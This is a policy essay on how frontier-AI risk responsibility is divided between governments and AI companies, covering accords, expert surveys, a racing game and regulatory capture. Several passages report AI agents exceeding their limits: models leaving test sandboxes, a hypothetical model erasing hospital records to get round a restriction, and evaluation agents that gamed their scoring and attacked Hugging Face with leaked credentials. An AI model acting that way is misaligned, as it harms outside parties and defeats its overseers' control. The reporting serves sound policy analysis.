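# Sharing responsibility for frontier AI risks between government and AI companies

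## What does it mean for government to share responsibility for AI risk?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train these models and are known as developers or labs. Leading developers now say that some risks of their best models are too large for a company to manage alone, and they ask government to share the responsibility. This request is ambiguous because "responsibility" covers several different jobs, and a company or a government can accept one of them while turning down the rest.

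Lawmakers usually define frontier models by the computing power or money used to train them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports from the developer of any model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, 2024). President Trump later revoked the order. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training begins, which makes it convenient for a law, but it is only a proxy for what the model can do, which is what worries people. The World Internet Conference, in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), defines frontier AI by capability and sets no numerical threshold. This definition addresses the concern more directly but is much harder to write into a statute.

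The risks at issue are societal-scale, meaning that the harm falls on the public at large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) separates malicious use from malfunctions, which include both unreliability and loss of control. An example of malicious use would be a person with little training in biology getting a model's help to make a dangerous virus. An example of unreliability would be a model that runs maintenance for an electricity company misreading a fault and blacking out a city. Loss of control means that a system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot readily stop it. Something like a mild form of this has already happened. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other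 organisations' systems without permission.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government, and the UK AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. US states such as California and New York have also passed their own laws on frontier models.

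### Five kinds of responsibility

Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, for instance whether a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model helps a terrorist is low enough to go ahead. Someone has to check that the safeguards work as the developer believes they do. If harm occurs, the victim bears the loss unless a court or insurer steps in. In an emergency, people have to shut off the model, warn people at risk and restore services. Someone also has to answer to the public, explaining openly what happened and risking the loss of office, money or reputation over it.

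The same party can decide, check, pay, respond and be held accountable. With frontier AI, these roles are mostly split between parties, and recent events in Washington show how easily this happens.

On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies (five developers and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's new term for AI. Under the accord, according to Mascellino, each company should run controls on its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor to check them again, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole process. The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies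 were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

Under the accord, the government took on none of the five jobs. The companies promised to do the checking and kept the power to decide, which they already had. The four layers don't cover compensating victims or handling a public emergency. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, one of the signatories, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

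The US government has taken on some testing of AI models but has been reluctant to open that work to scrutiny. In early August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders cannot judge a test if they don't know what it measures or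 what counts as passing, though some secrecy may be justified because a developer can train a model to pass a test it has seen.

Britain splits responsibility differently. Its AI Security Institute checks models but does not decide whether they are released, and it depends on developers for access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports from September 2026 that the institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. A government could instead promise to cover the losses from a disaster and leave every release decision to the companies. These very different arrangements both count as "sharing responsibility" in some sense.

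### One model, from training to accident

Before training a hypothetical American model called Kestrel, the developer's managers decide how large to make it, which dangerous abilities would cause them to stop, and what protections to build. In the United States today, these decisions are largely theirs. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, criticizes this arrangement because companies judge for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It proposes a common hazard scale. Federal agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires, much as the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into categories. Kestrel's developer would still design the model, but within limits set by officials.

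Once Kestrel exists, the developer's staff test it and find that it is good at breaking into computer networks. They add filters and test again. They may also invite CAISI, the British institute or a private evaluator to examine it, but these outsiders see only what the developer chooses to show them. Kolt and colleagues call this an information deficit. The developer knows how it trained the model, which tests went badly and where it had a near miss, and officials cannot weigh risks they haven't been told about. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose that developers routinely report this information to government. National security officials, in turn, know things about weapons and attackers that no AI company does. A shared scheme would try to combine what each side knows. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), for example, proposes combining the developer's own evaluation with outside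 assessors and, for the most advanced models, compulsory government tests before release.

Kestrel then has to decide whether to sell the model. The federal tests are voluntary, so a bad result does not by itself stop a release. Kestrel's managers judge the remaining risk acceptable and put the model on the market. A shared scheme could give officials a veto at this point, which would give them part of the decision. It could also let them publish their findings but leave the decision with the company, which would change only who does the checking.

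Eight months later, a contractor is using Kestrel to maintain the records systems of forty hospitals. A restriction blocks the model's work, so it finds a way around the restriction and erases the medication records in the process. The hospitals go back to paper records. Surgeons postpone operations, and some patients get the wrong drugs.

The developer can cut off the contractor's access within minutes if someone tells it what is happening. Everything after that falls to the hospitals and emergency services, and how well they cope depends on whether anyone prepared specifically for an AI incident. Few countries seem to have done much. The World Internet Conference assessed the public arrangements of 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found especially clear gaps in incident reporting, emergency response and learning from incidents. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements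 for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment relies on published information, so a country with good but unpublished plans would score badly. Under a shared scheme, Kestrel's developer would have to call a government official promptly, and that official would already have a plan for responding.

The patients and hospitals can sue the developer, the contractor or both, and they bear any losses they do not recover in court. Under a shared scheme, developers might insure one another through a mutual insurer, as *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes, or government might cover losses above some limit.

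The remaining part of responsibility is answering to the public. Today the developer's chief executive would do most of this, perhaps before a committee of Congress, while federal officials could truthfully say that they never approved Kestrel. If an agency had approved the model, the agency's director would have to answer for it too. This would benefit the public, who can vote against a government but not against a developer. But it would also let the developer say in its defence that the government tested the model, and it would give officials a reason to avoid taking on the job.

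### Why harm to outsiders gives government a role

The hospital patients never bought Kestrel, and no one asked them whether they accepted the risk. Economists call it an externality when a deal between two parties harms people outside it. Factory smoke is the textbook example. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the idea to frontier development, where firms capture the private gains but do not account for the risk of catastrophic harm to others when making decisions about releasing and scaling up models.

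A hypothetical example shows how this distorts a decision. Releasing a model would earn its developer $1 billion in profit, but with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that costs other people $5 trillion. The expected harm is 0.001 × $5 trillion, or $5 billion, so the release does more harm than good overall unless customers also gain more than $4 billion. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would hold the model back. But if the company is worth $500 billion, it can pay roughly that much at most. Its expected loss is then about $500 million, which is less than the $1 billion profit, so it still expects to gain from the release.

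Real companies are worth more than that, but the gap remains. Basu writes, citing Reuters, that in a leaked prospectus Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned prospective investors of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Those investors would at least have a share of the profits to offset the risk.

Competition makes the distortion worse. A developer that delays a release to work on safety loses customers to its rivals, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Each developer might prefer that all of them take more care, but still have no reason to go first.

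Developers have their own reasons to be careful, because customers leave products that fail and courts award damages. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds far less evidence of distorted incentives for frequent, low-severity accidents than for catastrophic ones. The incentives would be different for an accident on the scale of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, partly because it would damage the reputation of the whole industry, including careful companies. The externality argument is therefore strong for rare and enormous harms but fairly weak for ordinary product failures, and a government that used it to justify supervising every chatbot error would be applying it too broadly.

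Externalities justify some government roles better than others. If developers do not bear the cost of the risks they create, the obvious remedy is to make them bear it through taxes, liability or compulsory insurance. If government paid for the harm instead, developers would have no more incentive to reduce those risks, and might have less. Of the five jobs, paying is therefore the one that externalities give government the least reason to take over. There is a stronger case for government to decide and check, because payment cannot bring back the dead and a bankrupt developer cannot compensate anyone. For the worst outcomes, someone has to act beforehand on behalf of people who are not party to the deal. Government is the usual candidate because those people have some say in choosing it.

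### How 272 experts assign responsibility

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries on who is responsible for addressing AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The 24 risks included discrimination, weapons and loss of privacy. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

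For each risk, the panel scored seven kinds of actor on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) through 3 (moderately responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The definition of responsibility combined an actor's obligation to address the risk, its capability to do so, and its part in causing the harm. The panel scored vulnerability on a similar scale.

Developers of general-purpose models received median responsibility scores of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks. "Governance actors", which include governments, regulators and standards bodies, also received 4 to 5 on most of them. People affected by AI, whether or not they use it, received 2 to 3 for responsibility and 4 to 5 for vulnerability. One panellist held governance actors responsible "even more than private companies", because "it ultimately falls on them to protect the public". In the comments on discrimination, however, one expert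 wanted users to carry more of the responsibility than developers, and argued that a knife maker who had to answer for knife crime would end up selling blunt knives.

The broad pattern in the ratings is believable, and it matches how Saeri and colleagues describe aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where the public is most exposed to harm while manufacturers and regulators have the duty to prevent it. I would rely on the ratings for little beyond that pattern.

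The main difficulty is that the panel gave one score for responsibility as a whole, a limitation that Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. A 5 for government might mean that it should set the acceptable level of risk, run the tests, compensate victims or plan for emergencies. Experts who thought governments were obliged to act but incapable of doing so had to combine both opinions in one score. The scores are also not shares of a total. Developers and governments can both get a 5, and often both came close to it, so the ratings don't show how to divide the work between them.

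The panel's make-up also matters. About 79% of panellists came from Europe or North America. Some volunteered through a public form, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Only nine panellists worked at a frontier AI company and twelve in government, so few of the scores came from the two groups that scored highest. More panellists might not have helped much, however, because expertise in AI gives no special authority on normative questions, and Saeri and colleagues observe that disagreement about responsibility is largely normative. It depends on how people weigh the responsibility of whoever directly causes a harm against that of whoever made it possible.

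The panel did not assess whether each safeguard would work or how feasible it would be. A high score for governments therefore shows what the panel thinks they owe the public, but not whether they could deliver it. Saeri and colleagues also see a danger in their result: sharing responsibility among many actors can result in none of them taking it, and competition may push developers to press for weaker rules just when their own precautions are slipping.

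## Why would AI companies ask government to take responsibility?

Several of the largest AI developers want more regulation, which is unusual because most industries lobby for less. Their main explanation is that competition makes each developer unwilling to slow down alone, so each would like a rule that slows everyone. This explanation is fairly convincing, and a company can sincerely believe it while racing as hard as its rivals. The other reasons are more mixed. Some support a smaller role for government than the companies want. Developers also have an interest in sharing the blame, which they do not advertise.

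### From licences in 2023 to binding limits in 2026

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that "the regulation of AI is essential", according to *Asking Big Tech to police AI* (Pringle, 2024). He called for testing by companies and outsiders before release, licences or registration for models above a certain capability, and a new agency that could revoke licences. He rejected a six-month pause, saying that audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed delay. Later that year Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, told the British prime minister that "having a referee is a good thing".

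AI companies became less enthusiastic about regulation once there was a specific bill to consider. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks. Anthropic opposed an early version, then told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding "we are not certain of this". AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* calls this waffling.

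Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gives a different account of those years in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, so an early law might have required useless precautions and missed the important ones. He says Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary rules, where requirements of little value could take up 95% of the compliance effort. The company therefore backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents but let them decide whether to release a model.

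In June 2026 Amodei asked for much more, as Axios reported on 10 June in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He now wanted compulsory outside testing of large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Government would have the power to block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aeroplane. By the end of the month Anthropic had also raised the possibility of a coordinated pause in development. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent such a pause.

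Amodei's stated reason for the change was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability, he wrote, put banks, infrastructure and national security at risk. By September he had gone further, calling on developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to improve their models more slowly. He gave two new reasons: AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company.

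He also explained why a pause had made little sense to him in 2023. Models were too weak then to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the danger.

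### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other people to download. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. An agent, a model that works on its own with software tools, had to break into a target program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet, and disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

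*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from the agents' transcripts. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. While looking for a way to cheat, they discovered that a software store inside OpenAI let them leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

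Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found that uploading a malicious dataset would make Hugging Face's server release unrelated files. Around 700 agents eventually joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was out of bounds and unethical.

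OpenAI did not notice at first that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether it had lost any data. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff traced the break-in to their own agents, and the company publicly took responsibility on 21 July. These dates are from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

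The independent account deserves a fair amount of trust. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They took no payment from OpenAI and read its transcripts during six days on its premises. OpenAI could redact confidential material, but Wijk and colleagues report no important redactions other than those they flag.

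Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as prone to exceeding its limits, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a guess about future models, but the incident shows that a model can harm outsiders before it goes on sale. That is a problem for any scheme that tests models only shortly before release.

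The incident is weaker evidence that the risk is too large for one company to manage. OpenAI concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. It had a suitable precaution and was not using it, which is a good argument for having someone check but doesn't show that the task was beyond OpenAI. Amodei replies that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

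In June, a month before the attack, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block releases. The attack therefore cannot explain why he turned to binding regulation, though it may explain his later call to slow down.

### Competition as a two-company game

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. The company says it did so "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Its rivals were free to carry on. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by employees of AI companies, likewise says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

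A small game between two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, shows how the pressure works. Each chooses either to be cautious, holding a model back until its safeguards are ready, or to race. The numbers measure how well each company does, counting both its profits and its own share of the danger.

| | Birch is cautious | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder is cautious** | Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder 0, Birch 4 |
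| **Alder races** | Alder 4, Birch 0 | Alder 1, Birch 1 |

If Alder's managers expect Birch to be cautious, caution would give Alder 3, but racing would win over Birch's customers and give it 4. If they expect Birch to race, caution would give Alder 0 and racing would give it 1. Alder does better by racing in both cases, and Birch's managers reason the same way. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by being cautious. Exchanging promises to be cautious would not help, because each company gains by breaking its promise whatever the other does.

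If government imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that races, racing against a cautious rival brings 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 for caution. Racing against a rival that also races brings 1 − 2 = −1, less than the 0 for caution. Caution is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so both companies choose it and get 3, and neither incurs the penalty.

In the game, a company that races today would do better with the penalty than without it, so it has reason to want the penalty. This answers a common jibe about AI companies that call for caution. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) sarcastically wishes there were someone who could do something about it, implying that Altman could slow down himself.

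But the result depends on several things the table leaves out, including enforcement. Racing gains a company 1 whatever the other company does, so the expected penalty has to be more than 1. With a penalty of 2, inspectors would need to catch more than half of racers. If they catch only 40%, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and both companies go back to racing.

Foreign rivals are a harder problem. If Birch is in China, an American penalty cannot reach it. Alder stays cautious because it gets 0 that way and −1 if it races, while Birch races and gets 4. Each would have got 1 without the law, so the law leaves the company that obeys it worse off and gives its foreign rival an advantage. Amodei accepts this point. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that pacing "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian states.

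The companies may also be wrong about the risk. If they have exaggerated it, racing might really be worth 3.5 to each of them, and the penalty would hold everyone back needlessly. If they have underestimated it, the caution they are willing to accept might be much less than is needed. The public is not in the table, though it would suffer most of the harm.

The companies in the table also choose only once, whereas real developers release models every few months and watch one another closely. Suppose each company stays cautious until the other races, then races permanently. A company that races first gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round, so it is worse off unless it values each round at less than a third of the one before.

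So a truce might hold without government involvement. Each company would need to see what the other was doing, and one purpose of embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with access like an employee's, is to make that possible. The companies would also need to care about later rounds, which they may not if their managers believe that the first developer to automate AI research will win permanently. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating even when it would help.

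Amodei's own theory of competition raises another doubt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies attract better staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei tells them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He calls these effects very strong, but also says that the race to the bottom is "very real". If a good reputation were worth more than 1 point to a cautious company, caution would be the better choice even without a penalty. Amodei's request for a law suggests that he no longer expects reputation to be enough.

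### A law for the developer that will not sign

Even if most developers would honour an agreement, a developer that refused could take their customers. Amodei's answer is that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). The worry about holdouts is reasonable. Berkowitz notes that Musk had conspicuously stayed out of the industry's joint calls to slow down until September.

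Companies do sometimes follow one another voluntarily. When Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, Altman called it "a great idea" within hours and said OpenAI would do the same (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). But admitting evaluators costs a company little compared with giving up months of sales, and companies are more tempted to hold out when a promise would cost them more.

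An American statute would not be universal, however, because it covers only the developers that American courts can reach. It would also bind all of those developers to any mistakes it contains. Amodei gave this as a reason for his earlier caution, since a company can revise misguided voluntary rules much more easily than a government can change a law. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to legislate. That may be true of cyberattacks, where there are actual cases to learn from. But his earlier objection still applies strongly to the automation of AI research, which he describes as only just beginning.

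### Security and authority that companies lack

A foreign intelligence service might recruit an engineer to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer can vet its staff and record who opens which files, but it has no power to tap the foreign service's communications or arrest anyone. This is why Amodei wants developers to "work with the government to defend against major threat actors".

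Some of what the models discover also requires action that a company cannot take. According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. That attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. If a model found a practical one, its developer could warn every bank and ministry but could not make them replace their systems.

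These examples are good reasons for government to help protect models and to respond when something goes wrong. They are much weaker reasons for officials to decide whether a model is safe, because regulators, as Amodei concedes, "often lack the information needed to make the right decisions". In Forlini's account, the two companies detected the Hugging Face attack without help from any government agency.

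Developers also say that some choices are not theirs to make. According to Constantin, OpenAI holds that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". In 2024, Connor Leahy, a cofounder of the nonprofit research lab EleutherAI, said companies "shouldn't even have to answer" society-wide questions about AI, just as solving climate change is not the job of oil companies. Pringle reports his view that government should stop the damage or make the companies pay for it.

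It is hard to fault the principle that a chief executive cannot consent to a risk of death on behalf of strangers. But it also seems to imply that the companies should not go ahead without that consent while they ask government to act. A surgeon who lacks a patient's consent does not operate while campaigning for a better law on consent. Umoh points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the leaders giving the warnings are also trying to win the race.

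Amodei replies that if responsible developers stopped, authoritarian states would build the technology first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But Anthropic's managers would still be judging whether AI can be built safely, and they say society should settle that kind of question.

In his version of the argument from authority, Amodei asks for the power to decide to be divided, not handed entirely to the state. He writes in his June essay that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to "either governments or companies", and he wants checks on both. He asks for protections against government abuse because a government that could block models might use that power to punish critics or favour friends.

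### Cheaper rules and shared blame

A developer that operates throughout the United States has to follow each state's rules, and complying with one national rule could cost less. The saving depends on how the state rules differ. If one state requires an incident report within a day and another within fifteen days, the developer can report within a day and satisfy both. But if one state orders it to publish test results that another orders it to keep secret, it cannot obey both. Amodei favours a federal transparency standard, and he argues that international coordination of safety rules would make them more effective "as well as less burdensome to industry".

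This is an ordinary, legitimate business reason to want a single rule, but a weak rule would save the companies at least as much trouble as a strong one. If a weak federal law displaced the state laws (known as preemption), the public could end up with less protection than it has now. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, so giving up state rules in the hope of a federal one would be very risky.

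Evidence that companies want to avoid blame is more indirect, since a company would be foolish to admit that motive. The closest thing to a statement of it came in 2023, when Altman proposed in written answers to senators that AI services, the businesses that build on them and their users should share legal responsibility for harm, each according to the choices it controls. He did not ask government to take any of that responsibility.

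An official approval could still help a company in trouble. OpenAI has made commitments to state attorneys general about safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, argues that the Hugging Face attack involved such decisions and that OpenAI's nonprofit must answer for them. If a federal inspector had approved the test beforehand, OpenAI could have argued that the inspector shared responsibility.

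Executives may worry more about the political exposure. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays an Axios report from October that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water. They were also briefing members of Congress to try to shape the rules that would follow. OpenAI said its exercises covered a range of scenarios and treated none as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Sam Altman also publicly gave a partly political reason for slowing AI development, saying it would be worth it to keep up confidence in American AI companies (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026).

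Still, asking for strict oversight would be a poor way to escape blame. Amodei's essays are a written record that his company foresaw the danger, and a plaintiff's lawyer could use them against it. Warnings from embedded evaluators would add to that record. In American law, obeying a regulation does not usually protect a company from being sued unless a statute says so. A request for legal protection in exchange for oversight would be much stronger evidence of a wish to escape blame, but the frontier-model proposals in Amodei's June essay include no such request. The desire to share blame probably plays some part, as it would in any company, but the requests for oversight are poor evidence of how large a part.

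### Which companies are asking, and who speaks for them

AI companies' positions on regulation were far apart at the end of November 2026. Anthropic asked for the most. It wanted a law with compulsory risk assessments and audits, and a government power to block training as well as releases. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said that "there is no path forward without regulation". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control and, as quoted by VandeHei and Allen, looked forward to "working with governments to get this balance right". He was willing to negotiate, but his statements committed Google to very little.

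In November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that they prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. Altman had already urged countries to adopt shared standards in a September speech to the UN Security Council. But Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. In the game of Alder and Birch, both companies would keep racing under such a rule because it carries no penalty.

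Musk wrote "Dario is right" in September, which supports a general direction more than any particular law. Neither Meta nor the chipmaker Nvidia appears in the September and November accounts by Berkowitz and by VandeHei and Allen. Their absence doesn't show that they oppose regulation, but it is a reason not to count them among the companies asking for it.

Employees asked for government help before most of their leaders did. In July, more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and 1,386 have now signed. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, so that a slowdown would be possible. It does not ask the government to order one, and one signatory cautioned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

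Some staff now go much further than the executives. VandeHei and Allen summarise Axios reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. "Many" is imprecise, and people who sign statements or talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But their leaders clearly disagree with them. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and Altman and his cofounder Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Officials who consult only the chief executives, who argue for building more slowly, may never hear the case for stopping.

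## Are the companies' requests for regulation a bid for advantage?

The requests are probably in part a bid for advantage. Some of the rules that AI companies want would cost small companies a far larger share of their income than large ones, and Anthropic has asked government to require practices that it already follows. But Anthropic also supports rules that would slow its own research, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI held back training though no law required it. People can want both to prevent a catastrophe and to beat their rivals, and a rule that serves both aims may still be good.

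### How an industry gains from its own regulation

Economists call it regulatory capture when regulation comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. The idea goes back to George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that the rules operate "primarily for its benefit". Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

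Stigler starts from government's power to coerce, which companies lack. An industry with political influence could ask for cash, but new firms would rush in to share it, so the industry does better to ask government to keep new firms out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

Safety rules can protect an industry too. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which could damage the roads. Railways were losing freight to trucks, and they clearly influenced some of the limits. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared the states and found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railways mostly carried freight too far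 for trucks to compete, and where more of the roads had a good surface. These three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits on four-wheeled trucks. Both concern about the roads and the railways' commercial interests therefore seem to have shaped the rules.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains how rules like these gain public support. In the Independent Institute's summary of Yandle's example, Baptists supported bans on alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported the bans because they earned more from illegal sales. A politician could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists. Yandle says that industry wants "protection from competition, from technological change" and from losses, and that a carefully designed rule can provide this while seeming to serve only the public (quoted in Cafe Hayek, 2025). In AI,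 one person can be both Baptist and bootlegger, as when a chief executive warns of catastrophe while selling the product.

But we can't judge whether the ban was a good idea from the bootleggers' profits. According to a retrospective in ProMarket, Stigler "overclaims", and the economist Sam Peltzman offers a milder version of Stigler's theory. Conversable Economist (2022) gives Peltzman's example of American drug approval. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large firms can afford it much more easily than small ones. The requirement may still be good for health on balance. Similarly, the banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer but also drove many small banks out of business.

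Even in Stigler's own evidence, regulation doesn't always favour the largest firms. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8%. He thought this pattern was typical of industries with many firms, because small firms have more political influence than their sales would suggest. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, but thousands of startups build on AI, and they have influential allies in Washington, including David Sacks.

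### The charge against the companies in 2026

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He complained, in remarks quoted by VandeHei and Allen, that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models. A company that makes many small custom models for businesses would have to spread the same costs over much smaller sales.

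He had made a narrower objection in October, when a draft bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The draft treated any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his estimate that this is about a hundredth of the computing behind leading models. But he also wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On that occasion, at least, he objected mainly to which companies the bill covered.

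Sacks has also asked why AI companies need government permission to slow down, and Bolt (2026) describes this challenge with approval in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. A company can slow down alone without permission, but it would lose customers to its rivals, and companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to any relaxation of competition law for this purpose. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but calls the large American developers "a cartel by any other name" and compares their plans to the history of credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating firms official status without publishing criteria that would let others qualify. Companies paid these firms to rate their bonds. Twenty-five years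 later there were still only three, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

The comparison is a good warning about who chooses and pays outside evaluators. A law could avoid both mistakes by publishing the criteria and barring developers from paying for their own evaluations. "Cartel" fits a private agreement among developers better than it fits an act of Congress, which Cohere can lobby against like anyone else. Gomez also has a commercial interest, since Cohere would have to follow rules it hadn't shaped. He doesn't want a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" left in charge of AI safety, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026).

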